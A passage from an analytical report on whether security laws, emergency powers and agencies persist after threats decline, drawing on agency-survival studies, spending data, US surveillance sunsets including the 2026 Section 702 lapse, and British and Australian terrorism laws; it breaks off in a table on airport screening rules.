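There is little evidence on whether security bodies last longer than others. The thirteen factors do not include whether a body deals with security. Only two of the 63 New Deal organisations worked in foreign affairs. They lasted 43 years on average, longer than the other groups, but two organisations are far too few to support a conclusion.

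Indirect evidence suggests some security bodies should be hard to close. In the studies Kuipers and colleagues compared, regulators and bodies created by law tended to survive longer, though not in every study. The Transportation Security Administration, for example, is a regulator that Congress created by statute. Other security bodies are small offices that a cabinet secretary set up and can abolish.

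Planned expiry dates may shorten an organisation's life, but the results conflict. Lewis found that agencies designed to be temporary were about 3.7 times as likely as others to end in a given year. Among the New Deal organisations, the eleven with a sunset clause lasted 21.6 years on average, against 29.8 for the rest, but the difference in their risk of ending was not statistically significant. With so few cases, the true risk for those with a clause could have been anywhere from somewhat lower than for the rest to four times as high.

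### The closures of 2025 and 2026

When Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, Republicans also controlled both houses of Congress. Agencies created under full Democratic control therefore faced the conditions Lewis had found most dangerous. One was the US Agency for International Development, which John F. Kennedy established in 1961. The administration cancelled most of its programs, and on 1 July 2025 the State Department took over what remained. Congress had not voted to abolish the agency, but later that month it cancelled about $8 billion of foreign aid it had already approved.

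The same law withdrew $1.1 billion from the Corporation for Public Broadcasting, a private nonprofit that Congress created in 1967. The corporation's board voted in January 2026 to dissolve the organization.

The Department of Education, created in 1979, is harder to classify because by November 2025 it had lost staff and work but still existed in law. In March of that year it announced that it would cut its staff by about half, and Trump signed an order to prepare for its closure. A federal judge ordered the department to reinstate the employees, but in July the Supreme Court suspended that order while the case continued. In November the department announced agreements to hand several of its programs to other departments.

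Courts protected some smaller agencies. In November 2025 a federal judge in Rhode Island ruled that the administration had acted unlawfully in dismantling the Institute of Museum and Library Services and several other bodies. The institute then restored the grants it had cancelled. A Republican-controlled Congress created the institute in 1996, so Democratic origins don't explain why the administration chose every target.

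Some of the closures in homeland security removed checks on the government rather than restrictions on the public. In March 2025 the Department of Homeland Security shut its civil rights office and two ombudsman's offices, which handled complaints about immigration services and detention. After a lawsuit, the department said the offices still existed and would perform the duties required by law.

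These events show that a determined administration can dismantle an agency within months, even without a vote to abolish it. They are weak evidence that governments respond to reduced need, because the administration mainly cited waste and disagreement with the agencies' work. They also show how much a count depends on definitions. Under Lewis's rules, the Department of Education would count as still existing, but the foreign aid agency would probably count as having ended in 2025, because its identity, location and functions had all changed.

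### When an agency ends and its rules do not

Greasley and Hanretty (2016), who studied agency closures under parliamentary government, distinguish ending an agency from ending a policy. This distinction limits what any of these counts can show about restrictions, because a policy can continue after its agency closes. When Congress abolished the Federal Home Loan Bank Board, other agencies took over its duties and savings institutions remained under federal regulation. Hazel O'Leary, the energy secretary, told Congress in 1996 that most of her department's programs would continue even if it abolished the department.

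If nine out of ten of the endings in Lewis's data left the agency's functions running elsewhere, then a termination rate of 3.8 percent a year for agencies would mean a rate of about 0.4 percent for functions, close to Kaufman's rate for agencies. None of the counts measured how often functions continued elsewhere, so the 3.8 percent rate is compatible with rules that hardly ever end. Even a security program can outlast the office in charge of it, as BioWatch did when the homeland security office for weapons of mass destruction closed.

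A rule can also end while the agency that enforced it survives, as happened with the shoe rule, and a count of agencies would not include that change.

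## Statistical tests of whether crises leave government permanently larger

Economists have used spending data, which go back two centuries in some countries, to test whether government as a whole shrinks again after a crisis. Counts of agencies measure only how often government bodies close. The results of the spending tests are mixed, and spending and regulation don't always move together.

### How the test works

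A researcher takes a long series of government spending as a share of GDP and checks whether spending returned to its earlier path after each crisis. Suppose spending is 20 percent of GDP and rising by 0.2 points a year when a war begins. It jumps to 45 percent, then falls to 24 percent by ten years after the war began. That is 4 points above the pre-war level and 2 points above the 22 percent that spending would have reached on its pre-war trend. If spending is still 2 points above the trend thirty years later, the war had a lasting effect, provided nothing else pushed spending up in the meantime.

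The idea that wars leave government permanently larger comes from a history of British public spending. Peacock and Wiseman (1961), in *War-Related and Defense Expenditures*, noticed that real spending per head peaked in the two world wars and settled after each at a higher level than before the war. They called this the displacement effect. In peacetime, the taxes people will tolerate limit what a government can spend. A war raises that limit, and people go on tolerating the higher taxes afterwards, so the government can pay for programs it already wanted. On this account, spending would stay high even if a legislature repealed every wartime rule, because the money would go to something else.

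Later researchers measured how long a jump in spending lasts. In the simplest model, this year's spending share is a constant, plus *ρ* times last year's share, plus a random shock. If *ρ* is 1, a shock never fades. If it is 0.9, half the shock is gone in about seven years. Brian Goff applied this approach to American data for 1889–1995 and found that shocks were very persistent, especially after 1930. But in such a model, a sudden cut lasts as long as a sudden increase. Durevall and Henrekson (2010) pointed out in *The Futile Quest for a Grand Explanation of Long-run Government Expenditure* that shocks can explain why government grew only if upward ones are also larger or more common than downward ones. Goff did not test for this in his models.

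### Sweden and Britain over two centuries

Durevall and Henrekson used data for Sweden from 1800 to 2006 and for the United Kingdom from 1830 to 2006. They compared the ratchet with an older explanation, Wagner's law, which holds that government takes a larger share of the economy as people get richer. The table shows the percentage change in the spending share associated with a 1 percent rise in income per head.

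| Period | Sweden | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the data to the early 1860s | −1.15 | −1.36 |
| Early 1860s to 1913 | 0.17 | 0.86 |
| Early 1970s to 2006 | −0.04 | −0.07 |
| 1920–2006, allowing for the age of the population | 0.73 | 0.56 |

Neither explanation fits the whole period. In both Britain and Sweden, government took a smaller share of the economy in the 1910s than in the first half of the nineteenth century, although Britain had fought the Crimean and Boer wars in between. The First World War is the best case for displacement, because spending stayed above its pre-war level in both countries. After the Second World War, displacement appears in the British data only if one ignores the existing upward trend. Swedish spending peaked during economic crises in 1982 and 1993 and fell after each.

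From 1920 on, income and the number of children and old people explain much of the path of government spending. When Durevall and Henrekson allowed for the age of the population, departures from that path proved much less persistent. Their estimate of the share of a departure that remains after a year fell from 0.96 to 0.66 for Sweden and from 0.88 to 0.59 for Britain. The Swedish change means that half of a departure disappears in less than two years instead of 17. Much of what looks like a lasting shock may therefore be the slow effect of a changing population.

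They also tested whether recessions produce a ratchet, with the spending share rising more in bad years than it falls in good ones. Suppose income is 1 percent below its trend one year and 1 percent above it the next. If government responds equally to both, the spending share ends where it began. They estimated that Sweden's share between 1923 and 1936 would have ended 1.78 percent higher, so that a share of 20 percent would become about 20.4, but the difference was not statistically significant. In Britain the asymmetry was clearly significant between the wars. After 1948 it was 2.74 percent, significant only at the 10 percent level, and it accounted for close to 10 percentage points, or 70 percent, of the growth in the spending share up to 1984. But this post-war asymmetry arose mainly because spending grew quickly in good years, which a theory of crises does not predict.

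Durevall and Henrekson concluded that the ratchet is not a general cause of government growth. Their evidence is better on recessions than on major wars. They left the First World War out of the formal tests and statistically removed the effect of the Second where it distorted the results, so their conclusion about the two largest crises rests mostly on reading graphs.

### The Swedish objection

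In *Why Does Freedom Wax and Wane?*, the economist Tyler Cowen accepted that government grows in wartime and that a ratchet effect exists. But he argued that most of the growth would have happened without war. His main example was Sweden, which avoided both world wars and still built one of the largest governments in the West. He added that many Western countries had taken important steps towards larger government before 1914.

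The economist Bryan Caplan gave up Higgs's explanation after reading this, but partly returned to it when he saw figures for Sweden. He wrote on Econlib (2014) that the Second World War raised government's share of national product by about 25 percentage points in neutral Sweden, which had a wartime crisis without fighting, compared with 35 in the United States. Cowen replied in the comments that the figures contradicted Higgs, because Swedish spending went back to its long-run trend. Caplan answered that the trend had become steeper in the 1930s and that spending only partly fell back after the war.

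Caplan's figures mean that Sweden is a poor example of a country without a crisis. But they don't explain why its government spending overtook that of Britain, which fought in both wars. British spending was higher until the mid-1950s, and Sweden's rose above it during decades of peace and fast economic growth. If wars largely determined the size of government, Britain's should have been larger.

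### Many countries at once

Two countries are too few to settle the question, so other studies have used larger samples. Bjørnskov and Rode (2019), in *Crisis, Ideology, and Interventionist Policy Ratchets*, studied 69 countries from 1975 to 2015 and found that economic crises led to larger increases in government size and regulation under left-wing governments. An earlier version, *And Yet It Grows. Crisis, Ideology, and Interventionist Policy Ratchets* (2017), traced the increase in size mainly to government consumption, transfers and subsidies, and found that right-wing governments tended not to reverse it when they returned to power.

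The failure to detect a reversal after a change of government is some of the best support for a ratchet, since a new government has an obvious occasion to loosen crisis policies. It is still weaker evidence than a demonstration that no reversal took place. The 2019 article is suitably cautious, reporting "some evidence" that certain crisis policies tend to become permanent. The importance of ideology also counts against any theory that crises enlarge government regardless of who is in charge.

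Young and Bologna's *Crises and Government* (2016) examined 70 countries between 1966 and 2010 and found that crises mostly had no statistically significant effect on the size and scope of government five and ten years later. Inflation and currency crises were followed by less regulation after ten years, perhaps because governments blamed the old rules for the crises. But Saka, Ji and De Grauwe's *Financial Policymaking After Crises*, which examined financial policy in 94 countries from 1973 to 2015, found that financial crises can lead to re-regulation. The effect seems to depend on both the kind of crisis and the kind of rule.

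*War and the growth of government* (O'Reilly and Powell, 2015) covered all wars from 1965 to 2010 and measured the size of government separately from the scope of regulation. It found that wars permanently widened the scope of regulation but had no systematic effect on the size of government. If so, a study of spending alone would have missed this lasting expansion. But the regulation studied is mostly of business, credit and labour, and may have little to do with rules against deliberate attacks.

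### What spending data miss

Higgs has long complained that economists test his theory with the wrong data. In History News Network's *Underappreciated Aspects of the Ratchet Effect*, he wrote that changes in the scope and power of government don't leave records as easy to retrieve as those of spending.

Total government spending is too coarse a measure to show whether a narrow security rule persists. In an economy of $30 trillion, a rule that cost the government $30 million a year to enforce would account for 0.0001 percent of GDP. The government could abolish the rule or keep it forever without any visible change in the spending series. Travellers and firms bear most of the burden, and the time and money they spend don't appear in the budget.

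Spending data can still provide some evidence about large programs with staff and equipment. They also weaken the broadest claim, that government never shrinks. But evidence on narrow rules has to come from the laws themselves.

### Counter-terrorism laws

Mariaelisa Epifanio's *Legislative response to international terrorism* (2011) coded the regulations that 20 Western democracies adopted after September 2001. Such data are more useful for comparing how far countries tightened their rules than for studying how they loosened them, because the data end before Osama bin Laden was killed in 2011, at a time when few governments had judged the threat to be lower.

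Britain's limit on how long police can hold a terrorism suspect without charge is easy to track over a longer period because it is a number of days. The limit was 7 days in 2000. Parliament raised it to 14 in 2003 and to 28 in 2006, after the London bombings. In January 2011 a new government let the 28-day limit lapse, and it returned to 14. This looks like a partial ratchet, since the limit remained 7 days above its 2000 level. However, the reduction came from a change of government and concern for civil liberties, not from a lower threat assessment. The official threat level was "severe" when the limit fell, and the government did not lower it until that July.

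Emergency powers can also outlast an emergency when legislators write them into ordinary law. France ended its state of emergency in November 2017, two years after the Paris attacks. Parliament had passed a law the month before that gave the authorities milder versions of several emergency powers, and it made those powers permanent in 2021. A dataset that recorded only the state of emergency would miss them and show a complete reversal.

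### National emergencies and war authorisations

In 1973 a US Senate committee found that four national emergencies were still in force, the oldest from 1933. Three years later Congress passed a law that cancelled the powers that depended on them and made each new emergency end after a year unless the president renewed it. Presidents have routinely renewed most of the new emergencies. More than 40 were in force in 2025, the oldest declared by Jimmy Carter over Iran in November 1979.

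Most of these emergencies support economic sanctions, and ending one usually means lifting the sanctions. Presidents sometimes end them when circumstances change, as Barack Obama did for Liberia, Côte d'Ivoire and Myanmar in 2015 and 2016, and Joe Biden did for Burundi in 2021. For the rest, the president states each year that the threat continues. Officially, the threat has not fallen, so these cases can't pass the test for a ratchet even if little danger remains. An outside assessment would be more informative, but the statute doesn't require one.

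War authorisations offer a cleaner test because some of the enemies they name no longer exist. Congress authorised force against Iraq in 1991 and again in 2002. Saddam Hussein's government fell in 2003, but both laws stayed in force, and in 2020 the first Trump administration cited the 2002 law to justify killing an Iranian general in Baghdad. The Senate voted to repeal both laws in March 2023 (Harris, 2023, *Senate votes to repeal Iraq war authorizations*), but the House did not follow. Congress repealed them in the annual defence act that Trump signed in December 2025, 22 years after the Iraqi government fell.

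A 1957 resolution meant to counter communist aggression in the Middle East has lasted even longer. It is still law, and KSL's *Sen. Mike Lee spearheads effort to repeal the country's oldest military authorization* describes an attempt to remove it decades after the Soviet collapse. The case passes the test because the threat clearly fell and Congress could have repealed the law but did not. The cause may simply be neglect, since an unused law imposes almost no burden and gives nobody much reason to spend time repealing it.

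The September 2001 authorisation also remains in force, and presidents have used it against groups that did not exist when Congress passed it. In *It's Time to Repeal the 2001 Authorization for Use of Military Force*, Dixon (2026) argues that successive administrations stretched it beyond any reasonable reading. In *The 25th Anniversary of the 2001 AUMF*, Goldsmith (2026) considers the authorisation "not terribly important today." Presidents also claim authority under the Constitution to use force without Congress, so repeal might take away less power than its supporters hope.

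### Pandemic measures

The Covid-19 pandemic is the largest recent test of whether governments give up emergency measures, although it was not an attack. According to *What Happens to Civic Space After COVID?* by ICNL, a civic freedom organisation, 175 countries adopted such measures. ICNL warned that they might stay in place, as some had after 2001. International IDEA's *Taking Stock After Two Years of COVID-19* (2022) found that 59 percent of 166 countries, or about 98, invoked some state of legal exception. Governments declared as many states of emergency in the first wave as in the previous ten years, according to *As many state of emergency declarations during the first wave* (2021), a summary of University of Gothenburg research.

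All 50 American states declared emergencies in early 2020, and half still had one at the end of February 2022, according to Ballotpedia's *COVID-19 emergency orders still active in 25 states* (2022). Courts ended two of the emergencies. Michigan's supreme court ruled in October 2020 that the governor could not extend the emergency without the legislature, and Wisconsin's supreme court ended that state's emergency in March 2021 by four votes to three. Seven states, including New York and Virginia, ended their emergencies and later declared new ones. Governors could restart an emergency with little more than a signature, so they risked little by ending one while the danger might still return.

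An emergency declaration could remain in force without restricting anyone. Some states kept theirs partly because the federal government paid extra food aid only to states that had one. Counting declarations can also miss restrictions, because governments acted through special pandemic statutes too, which Lex-Atlas: Covid-19's *Emergency Powers Data* records separately.

The most noticeable restrictions, such as stay-at-home orders and business closures, had almost all ended by mid-2023. China abandoned its strict controls in December 2022. In the United States, the national emergency ended in April 2023, when Biden signed a congressional resolution, and the separate public health emergency ended in May. Some places loosened restrictions well before the danger had passed. Texas dropped its mask requirement in March 2021, before most of its residents had received a vaccine.

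These restrictions disrupted nearly everyone's life every day, so large numbers of people wanted them gone. Officials also published counts of infections and deaths, which let the public see the threat fall. Most security rules lack these features. An airport search takes each traveller a few minutes, and nobody can publish a daily count showing that there are fewer plots.

Some measures did outlast their stated reason. In March 2020 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency, issued an order that let border officials expel migrants quickly, to limit infection. In April 2022 it decided the order was no longer necessary. More than 20 states sued to keep it, and a federal judge blocked the change, so expulsions continued until May 2023. The order had acquired a second purpose, limiting border crossings, and the states defended it mainly for that purpose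 after the health reason had gone.

Less visible rules are harder to track. *Post-crisis emergency legislation consolidation* (2023), an article in the European Journal of Risk Regulation, argues that policymakers used the emergency to pass rules in areas that were not critical to it, with little outside scrutiny, and calls the return to normal order "debatable." *Never Letting a Crisis Go to Waste*, a paper on the regulatory ratchet, introduces yearly data on restrictions in each American state. The data cover 2018 to 2020, so they can show how much states tightened their rules but not whether those rules were later loosened.

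Many changes that became permanent relaxed older rules. A number of states kept laws that let restaurants sell takeaway cocktails. Legislatures also cut back the powers that officials had just used, and by September 2021 Kaiser Health News had counted at least 26 states with new laws that permanently weakened public health authority. Higgs's account predicts that each crisis begins with more government powers than the last, but health officials in those states will have fewer powers in the next epidemic than they had in 2019.

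## Laws with expiry dates: US surveillance powers after 2001

A president can protect an existing power by vetoing its repeal, but a sunset clause, or expiry date, removes that protection. A bare majority of the House can end the power by voting against its renewal, and 41 senators can end it by refusing to close debate. If powers outlast threats mainly because nobody gets round to removing them, those with expiry dates should lapse fairly often. If Congress repeatedly votes to renew them, inertia can't be the main explanation.

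Congress put expiry dates on many of the surveillance powers it granted after September 2001, partly to win over doubters such as Dick Armey, then the Republican House majority leader. Two of these powers produced most of the later disputes. Section 215 of the Patriot Act let the FBI obtain business records with a secret court order, and the National Security Agency (NSA) used it to collect records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), added in 2008, let agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad from American phone and internet companies without a court order for each target. The agencies also collected Americans' messages to and from those foreigners, and the FBI could search them without a warrant.

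### Twenty years of renewals and lapses

| Date | What Congress did | Did a changed threat assessment play a part? |
|---|---|---|
| March 2006 | Made permanent 14 of the 16 Patriot Act provisions that were due to expire at the end of 2005; extended the other two, including Section 215, to the end of 2009 | No. The dispute was about civil liberties and a newly exposed NSA wiretapping program |
| February 2008 | Let the Protect America Act, a six-month forerunner of Section 702, lapse after a 15-day extension | No. The House and the president disagreed about legal immunity for phone companies |
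| December 2009 to May 2011 | Extended Section 215 four times, finally to June 2015 | Only as a reason to renew, after the killing of Osama bin Laden |
| December 2012 | Renewed Section 702 for five years | No, although officials thought al-Qaeda's leadership had weakened |
| June 2015 | Let Section 215 lapse for about two days, then restored it without bulk collection | No. Edward Snowden had revealed the phone records program in 2013 |
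| January 2018 | Renewed Section 702 for six years | No |
| March 2020 | Let Section 215 lapse | No. The dispute was about FBI errors and a threatened veto |
| April 2024 | Renewed Section 702 for two years, with new limits on FBI searches | Only as a reason to renew |
| June 2026 | Let Section 702 lapse | Only as a reason to renew. Officials called the threat elevated |

In these cases, Congress never ended or narrowed a power because officials thought the danger had shrunk. Supporters of renewal often mentioned the threat, but usually in terms that would apply at any level of danger. For example, when Donald Trump signed the 2018 renewal, he cited the need "to detect and prevent attacks before they happen," according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026).

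The assessed threat came closest to falling in 2011 and 2012. American forces killed bin Laden on 2 May 2011, and less than four weeks later Congress extended Section 215 for four years. Harry Reid, the Senate majority leader, argued that a lapse would increase the risk of a retaliatory attack. In January 2012 James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, told Congress that he expected al-Qaeda's central leadership to keep losing influence. Congress renewed Section 702 that December without changing it. These renewals don't necessarily show that surveillance powers persist regardless of the threat, because Clapper was also worried about al-Qaeda's regional affiliates, and Section 702 was never only about terrorism. The agencies also used it against spies, hackers and weapons smugglers, so a weaker al-Qaeda removed only one of the reasons for it.

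Expiry dates seem to have affected which Patriot Act powers survived. After 2006, three powers still had them: Section 215, roving wiretaps that follow a suspect from phone to phone, and a 2004 provision on foreign suspects with no known link to a terrorist group. All three lapsed in March 2020, and Congress did not revive them. The 14 provisions it had made permanent are still law, although it has amended some. This comparison exaggerates the effect of expiry dates, because Congress kept them on the powers that were already the most disputed.

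Evidence that a power was useless had more influence than evidence about the threat. In January 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, reported that it had found no case in which the phone records program made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. Congress ended bulk collection the next year, even though officials were more worried about the Islamic State than they had been about al-Qaeda for some time. A narrower replacement cost about $100 million over four years and led to one significant investigation. The NSA shut it down in 2019, so the best-known use of Section 215 had ended before the section lapsed. The board judged Section 702 valuable in both 2014 and 2023, and Congress kept renewing it.

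### How Section 702 lapsed

The 2024 renewal extended Section 702 of FISA for two years, to 20 April 2026. In November 2025, *Mum's the Word on FISA Section 702 Reauthorization* (Marquis, 2025) suggested that the success of the 2024 reforms might help win support for a renewal without further changes. *Congress Leaves Contentious Spy Law on the Brink of Expiration* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reported that Trump asked for one lasting 18 months and cited the military operations in Iran.

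Some House Republicans wanted the FBI to get a warrant before searching the data for Americans. An amendment to require this had failed in 2024 on a tied vote, 212 to 212. *Trump signs bill extending controversial surveillance powers until April 30* (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2026) describes how an 18-month bill and a five-year bill both collapsed in mid-April. Congress extended the powers by ten days instead. On 29 April the House passed a three-year renewal by 235 to 191, but the Senate would not take it up. The next day both chambers passed a second extension, to 12 June, with the House voting 261 to 111. The Washington Times (2026) called it a 45-day extension, though 12 June was 43 days away.

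By early June the two parties' negotiators had a deal. Cotton and Grassley (2026), the Republican chairmen of the Senate's intelligence and judiciary committees, wrote to the White House that their three-year compromise would have received nearly 70 Senate votes. The bill would have required an FBI lawyer to approve each search for an American, according to the Senate Republican Leader's *Senate Democrats Must Not Let FISA Section 702 Lapse* (2026). It would not have required a judge's approval.

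Then Trump chose Bill Pulte, a housing finance official with no national security experience, as acting director of national intelligence. Democrats feared that he would use intelligence against Trump's opponents, and even those closest to the intelligence agencies withdrew their support. On 5 June the Senate rejected a motion to move forward by 52 votes to 47. On 11 June the House rejected an extension to 2 July, with 198 votes in favor and 218 against. The bill needed two thirds of the votes under the procedure House leaders had chosen, but it did not get even half. Nineteen Republicans and all but seven Democrats voted no. The following night all of Title VII of the surveillance act, including Section 702, expired.

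Nobody in the House debate of 10 June argued that the threat had fallen (Congressional Record, 2026). Rick Crawford, the Republican chairman of the intelligence committee, spoke of an "elevated threat level" and listed the football World Cup, the country's 250th birthday and Iranian attacks on American troops. Jim Jordan, the Republican chairman of the judiciary committee, had supported a warrant requirement in 2024 but now said the conflict with Iran was one reason he would accept a short renewal without one. So the threat influenced some members, but only toward renewal. Opponents of renewal talked about warrants, the FBI's record and Pulte.

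The vote fits poorly with the blame mechanism, because supporters of the law had made clear whom they would blame for an attack. The Washington Times (2026) reported that House Speaker Mike Johnson said of the Democrats who applauded the result, "that video is going to live in infamy." Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the intelligence committee, had made a similar argument in an April interview, reposted by the blog politicalnewsz1 (2026). He imagined a bomb in Grand Central Terminal three months after a lapse and said he would have little doubt about the cause, but he still opposed the extension in June.

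Himes could blame Trump for making the appointment when a deal was close. Responsibility was also spread over 218 members, none of whom had proposed to repeal anything. These conditions should narrow the gap between the blame for loosening a rule and the blame for keeping it. A no vote was also less dangerous than it looked, for a more practical reason.

### Why collection continued

Under Section 702, the attorney general and the director of national intelligence sent the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court a certification describing their procedures, and the court could approve it for up to a year. The government could then direct companies to hand over the communications of any target covered by the procedures. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that, under a grandfathering clause, any order, authorization or directive in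 force at the repeal "shall continue in effect until the date of the expiration."

The court had reportedly approved a new certification in March 2026, so collection could continue until 17 March 2027, about nine months after the law authorizing it expired. Companies still had to cooperate, could be fined $250,000 a day if they refused, and kept their protection from lawsuits.

A similar clause had already been tested in court. After the Protect America Act lapsed in February 2008, a company disputed a directive it had received earlier, and the surveillance court ruled that the directive was still binding. The week of the lapse, officials said they had lost intelligence because some companies were hesitating, but they soon announced that the companies were cooperating again. Crawford predicted similar trouble in 2026. Glenn Gerstell, a former NSA general counsel, told NPR that the lapse was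 clearly not "a horrific risk," though he thought it irresponsible to accept any risk Congress could avoid, according to Michigan Public's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026).

The looser clause for Section 215 covered any investigation that had begun before the lapse, so the FBI could keep using the old power for years in a long-running case. The power therefore outlasted the expiry date in the statute, and nobody outside the government could easily say when agents last used it.

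Grandfathering protects a surveillance program, but it also makes a lapse easier to tolerate. Roll Call's *Where has all the FISA fire gone?* (2026) reported a month after the repeal that members of Congress had turned to other matters, in part because collection was continuing. Derrick Van Orden, a Wisconsin Republican, described the program roughly as "sort of dark, it's not really dark." While the orders last, Congress can also restore the law easily, since the databases and the arrangements with companies are still in place. In terms of the earlier argument about hysteresis, restarting the program stays easy until March 2027 and then becomes harder.

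After that date the government would generally need a separate court order for each target, with probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent. The program had 349,823 targets in 2025, while the court has typically issued only a few hundred individual orders a year, so most of the collection would have to stop or move to another legal basis. Cotton and Grassley had asked the White House to draft an executive order "if necessary" to fill the gap. If a president issued one, some of the surveillance would continue after the law expired, much as an agency's functions can continue after it closes.

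### The attempt to restore the law

The dispute changed after the law expired. On 17 June Trump wrote that he would not approve a renewal unless Congress also passed his election bill, the SAVE America Act. In late July the Senate confirmed Jay Clayton as permanent director of national intelligence. This ended Pulte's temporary appointment and removed the Democrats' most immediate objection, but Congress still did not renew the law.

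After the Democrats won majorities in both houses of the next Congress in November, supporters of Section 702 decided to hurry its renewal. Baratta (2026) reported in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* that Mike Rounds, a Republican senator, wanted to attach the renewal to the annual defence act before the new members arrived. Himes, who was in line to chair the House intelligence committee, warned that waiting would produce "a very different 702" early in 2027. He preferred to "take the win that's on the table," a position Demand Progress (2026) attacked in *Jim Himes Betrays Dems by Endorsing Trump's Surveillance Agenda*.

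Opponents also saw an opportunity. Ron Wyden, a Democratic senator who has long campaigned for a warrant requirement, told The Intercept that he had never felt so close to real reform (Sledge, 2026, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*). More than 25 civil society groups wrote to Congress on 12 November to oppose adding the law to the defence act at the last stage, when members could not vote on it separately. Congress had used the defence act this way in December 2023 to extend Section 702 for four months.

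The director of national intelligence, the attorney general and the director of the CIA wrote to Congress that month that delay would put lives at risk at home and among troops abroad. On 18 November the negotiators had not decided whether to include the law in the defence act. Section 702 remained repealed on 4 December, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), but the agencies were still collecting under the March certification.

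### Britain and Australia

The threat fell more clearly in Britain. Parliament passed the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act within days of the Birmingham pub bombings of November 1974, which killed 21 people. The act was to last six months, but Parliament renewed and re-enacted it for a quarter of a century, then replaced it with the permanent Terrorism Act 2000. By then the main parties to the conflict in Northern Ireland had signed the Good Friday Agreement of 1998, and the violence that had led to the temporary acts had greatly declined.

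This case nearly meets the test for a ratchet. Parliament had a chance to loosen the law every year, and it made the powers permanent when the original threat was at its lowest for decades. But the government had first asked what powers the country would need if peace in Northern Ireland lasted. In 1996 a judge, Lord Lloyd, reported on that question and recommended permanent legislation because of international terrorism. A splinter group also killed 29 people at Omagh four months after the 1998 peace agreement. And Parliament dropped some of the harshest powers in 1998, when it let the power to ban suspects from Great Britain lapse and repealed the power to intern people without trial in Northern Ireland.

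The UK's 28-day limit on detention without charge, which fell back to 14 days in January 2011, shows how much the default matters. Both houses had to approve the longer limit each year, so the new government only had to let the order expire. Police had held 11 people for more than 14 days since 2006, but nobody since 2007. The government also drafted emergency bills to restore the 28-day limit if necessary, which made the change easy to reverse, so ministers did not have to wait for the threat level to fall.

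Australia offers the closest match between a falling threat level and a renewal. In 2005 its parliament created control orders, which restrict where suspects may go and whom they may meet, and preventative detention orders, which allow short detention without charge. Both were to expire after ten years, but parliament extended them in 2014, 2018 and 2021. In November 2022 the domestic security agency, ASIO, lowered the national terrorism threat level from "probable" to "possible," its first reduction since 2014. Parliament extended the powers for another year at about that time, and in 2023 for three more, until December 2026, with some added safeguards.

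This case meets the test for a ratchet, though keeping the system may still have been sensible. ASIO raised the threat level back to "probable" in August 2024, 21 months after lowering it, and a government that expected this had a good reason to keep the system in place. That argument is stronger for control orders than for preventative detention, which federal police had not used as of 2021.

Another Australian power did end because it was unnecessary. From 2003 ASIO could ask for a warrant to detain people for questioning, including people not suspected of a crime. The power was to last three years. In 2006 a parliamentary committee proposed extending it by a little over five years, and the government chose ten. ASIO never used the detention power, and two successive independent monitors of security law recommended its repeal. Parliament abolished it in 2020, when the threat level was the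 same as in 2015, but at the same time expanded ASIO's power to question people without detaining them.

### How legislatures use the deadline

Political scientists broadly agree that expiry dates force legislatures to act. In *Congress and the Politics of Problem Solving* (2012), E. Scott Adler and John Wilkerson argued that expiring laws set much of Congress's agenda, because members have to return to subjects they might prefer to avoid. The law professor Jacob Gersen, in *Temporary Legislation* (2007), saw this as an advantage, since a legislature can learn from a law's first years before committing to it.

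Studies of antiterrorism law have been less optimistic about learning from sunset clauses. John Finn, in *Sunset Clauses and Democratic Deliberation* (2010), doubted that these clauses lead to the careful debate their supporters promise. Nicola McGarrity, Rishi Gulati and George Williams, in *Sunset Clauses in Australian Anti-Terror Laws* (2012), were similarly disappointed with Australia's reviews. One problem is that a deadline also puts pressure on the law's critics. In the memo *Rep. Jim Himes Is Misleading His Colleagues* (2026), Restore The Fourth, a group that campaigns against mass surveillance, complains that officials warn of disaster before every sunset and that Congress is then often "stampeded" into renewing without reforms.

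A review works better when someone has time to prepare it. In Texas, where most state agencies expire about every 12 years unless the legislature renews them, a commission with its own staff studies each agency first. Since 1977 the state has abolished roughly 40 agencies this way and merged or transferred about 50 more. Few of them dealt with anything as frightening as terrorism, so security powers would probably end less often under the same procedure.

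Congress can win concessions even when it reviews a power in a hurry. The FBI ran 119,383 searches for Americans in Section 702 data in 2022, more than 57,000 in 2023 and 5,518 in 2024. Congress wrote the bureau's own approval rules into law in 2024. The number rose to 7,413 in 2025, still 94 percent below 2022. Much of the fall came before the 2024 law, but the bureau knew throughout that it would soon need votes in Congress to keep the power. The official counts may be too low. Jamie Raskin, the senior Democrat on the judiciary committee, told the House that the FBI had built a system for reviewing Americans' data that bypassed the new rules, and that the bureau did not know how many searches it had run.

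Section 702 had less support in the House in 2026 than in 2012, although Higgs's account of crises would suggest that repeated votes make a power more acceptable. The House renewed it by 301 to 118 (72 percent) in 2012, 256 to 164 in 2018 and 273 to 147 in 2024, and the bill it passed in April 2026 got 55 percent of the vote. Distrust of particular presidents explains some of the decline. But each deadline also gave critics a reason to collect evidence of abuse and an occasion to present it, which they lack when a power is permanent.

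The bargaining helps explain why the threat matters so little. Hardly anyone in the House debate of June 2026 wanted Section 702 to disappear. Raskin suggested renewing it for ten years if it included a warrant requirement, and Himes called for its renewal five months after he had opposed the extension. Members were using the deadline to seek better terms, and the law lapsed because they couldn't agree on them, much as the chemical security program had lapsed in 2023 despite wide support. A lower threat would have weakened the government's position in the negotiation, but the sunset clause did not require anyone to check whether the threat was lower.

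## Airport screening rules that officials tried to loosen

Most airport screening rules have no expiry date, so they stay in force until an official changes them and takes responsibility for the change. In the United States, that official usually works for the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) or its parent department and can often act without a vote in Congress. The table compares four rules that the TSA relaxed or tried to relax.

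| Rule | Public reason for loosening | Threat assessment cited? | Who objected | Result | Who got the blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small scissors and tools, 2005 | Locked cockpit doors, air marshals and armed pilots; more time to look for bombs | Yes | A minority of aviation groups and experts | TSA allowed them | Nobody; no reported attack by February 2007 |
| Pocketknives, 2013 | Locked cockpit doors; more time to look for bombs; rules abroad | Yes, TSA's view that small knives no longer threatened the aircraft | Flight attendants, airlines, members of Congress | TSA dropped the plan | TSA's head, before the change took effect |
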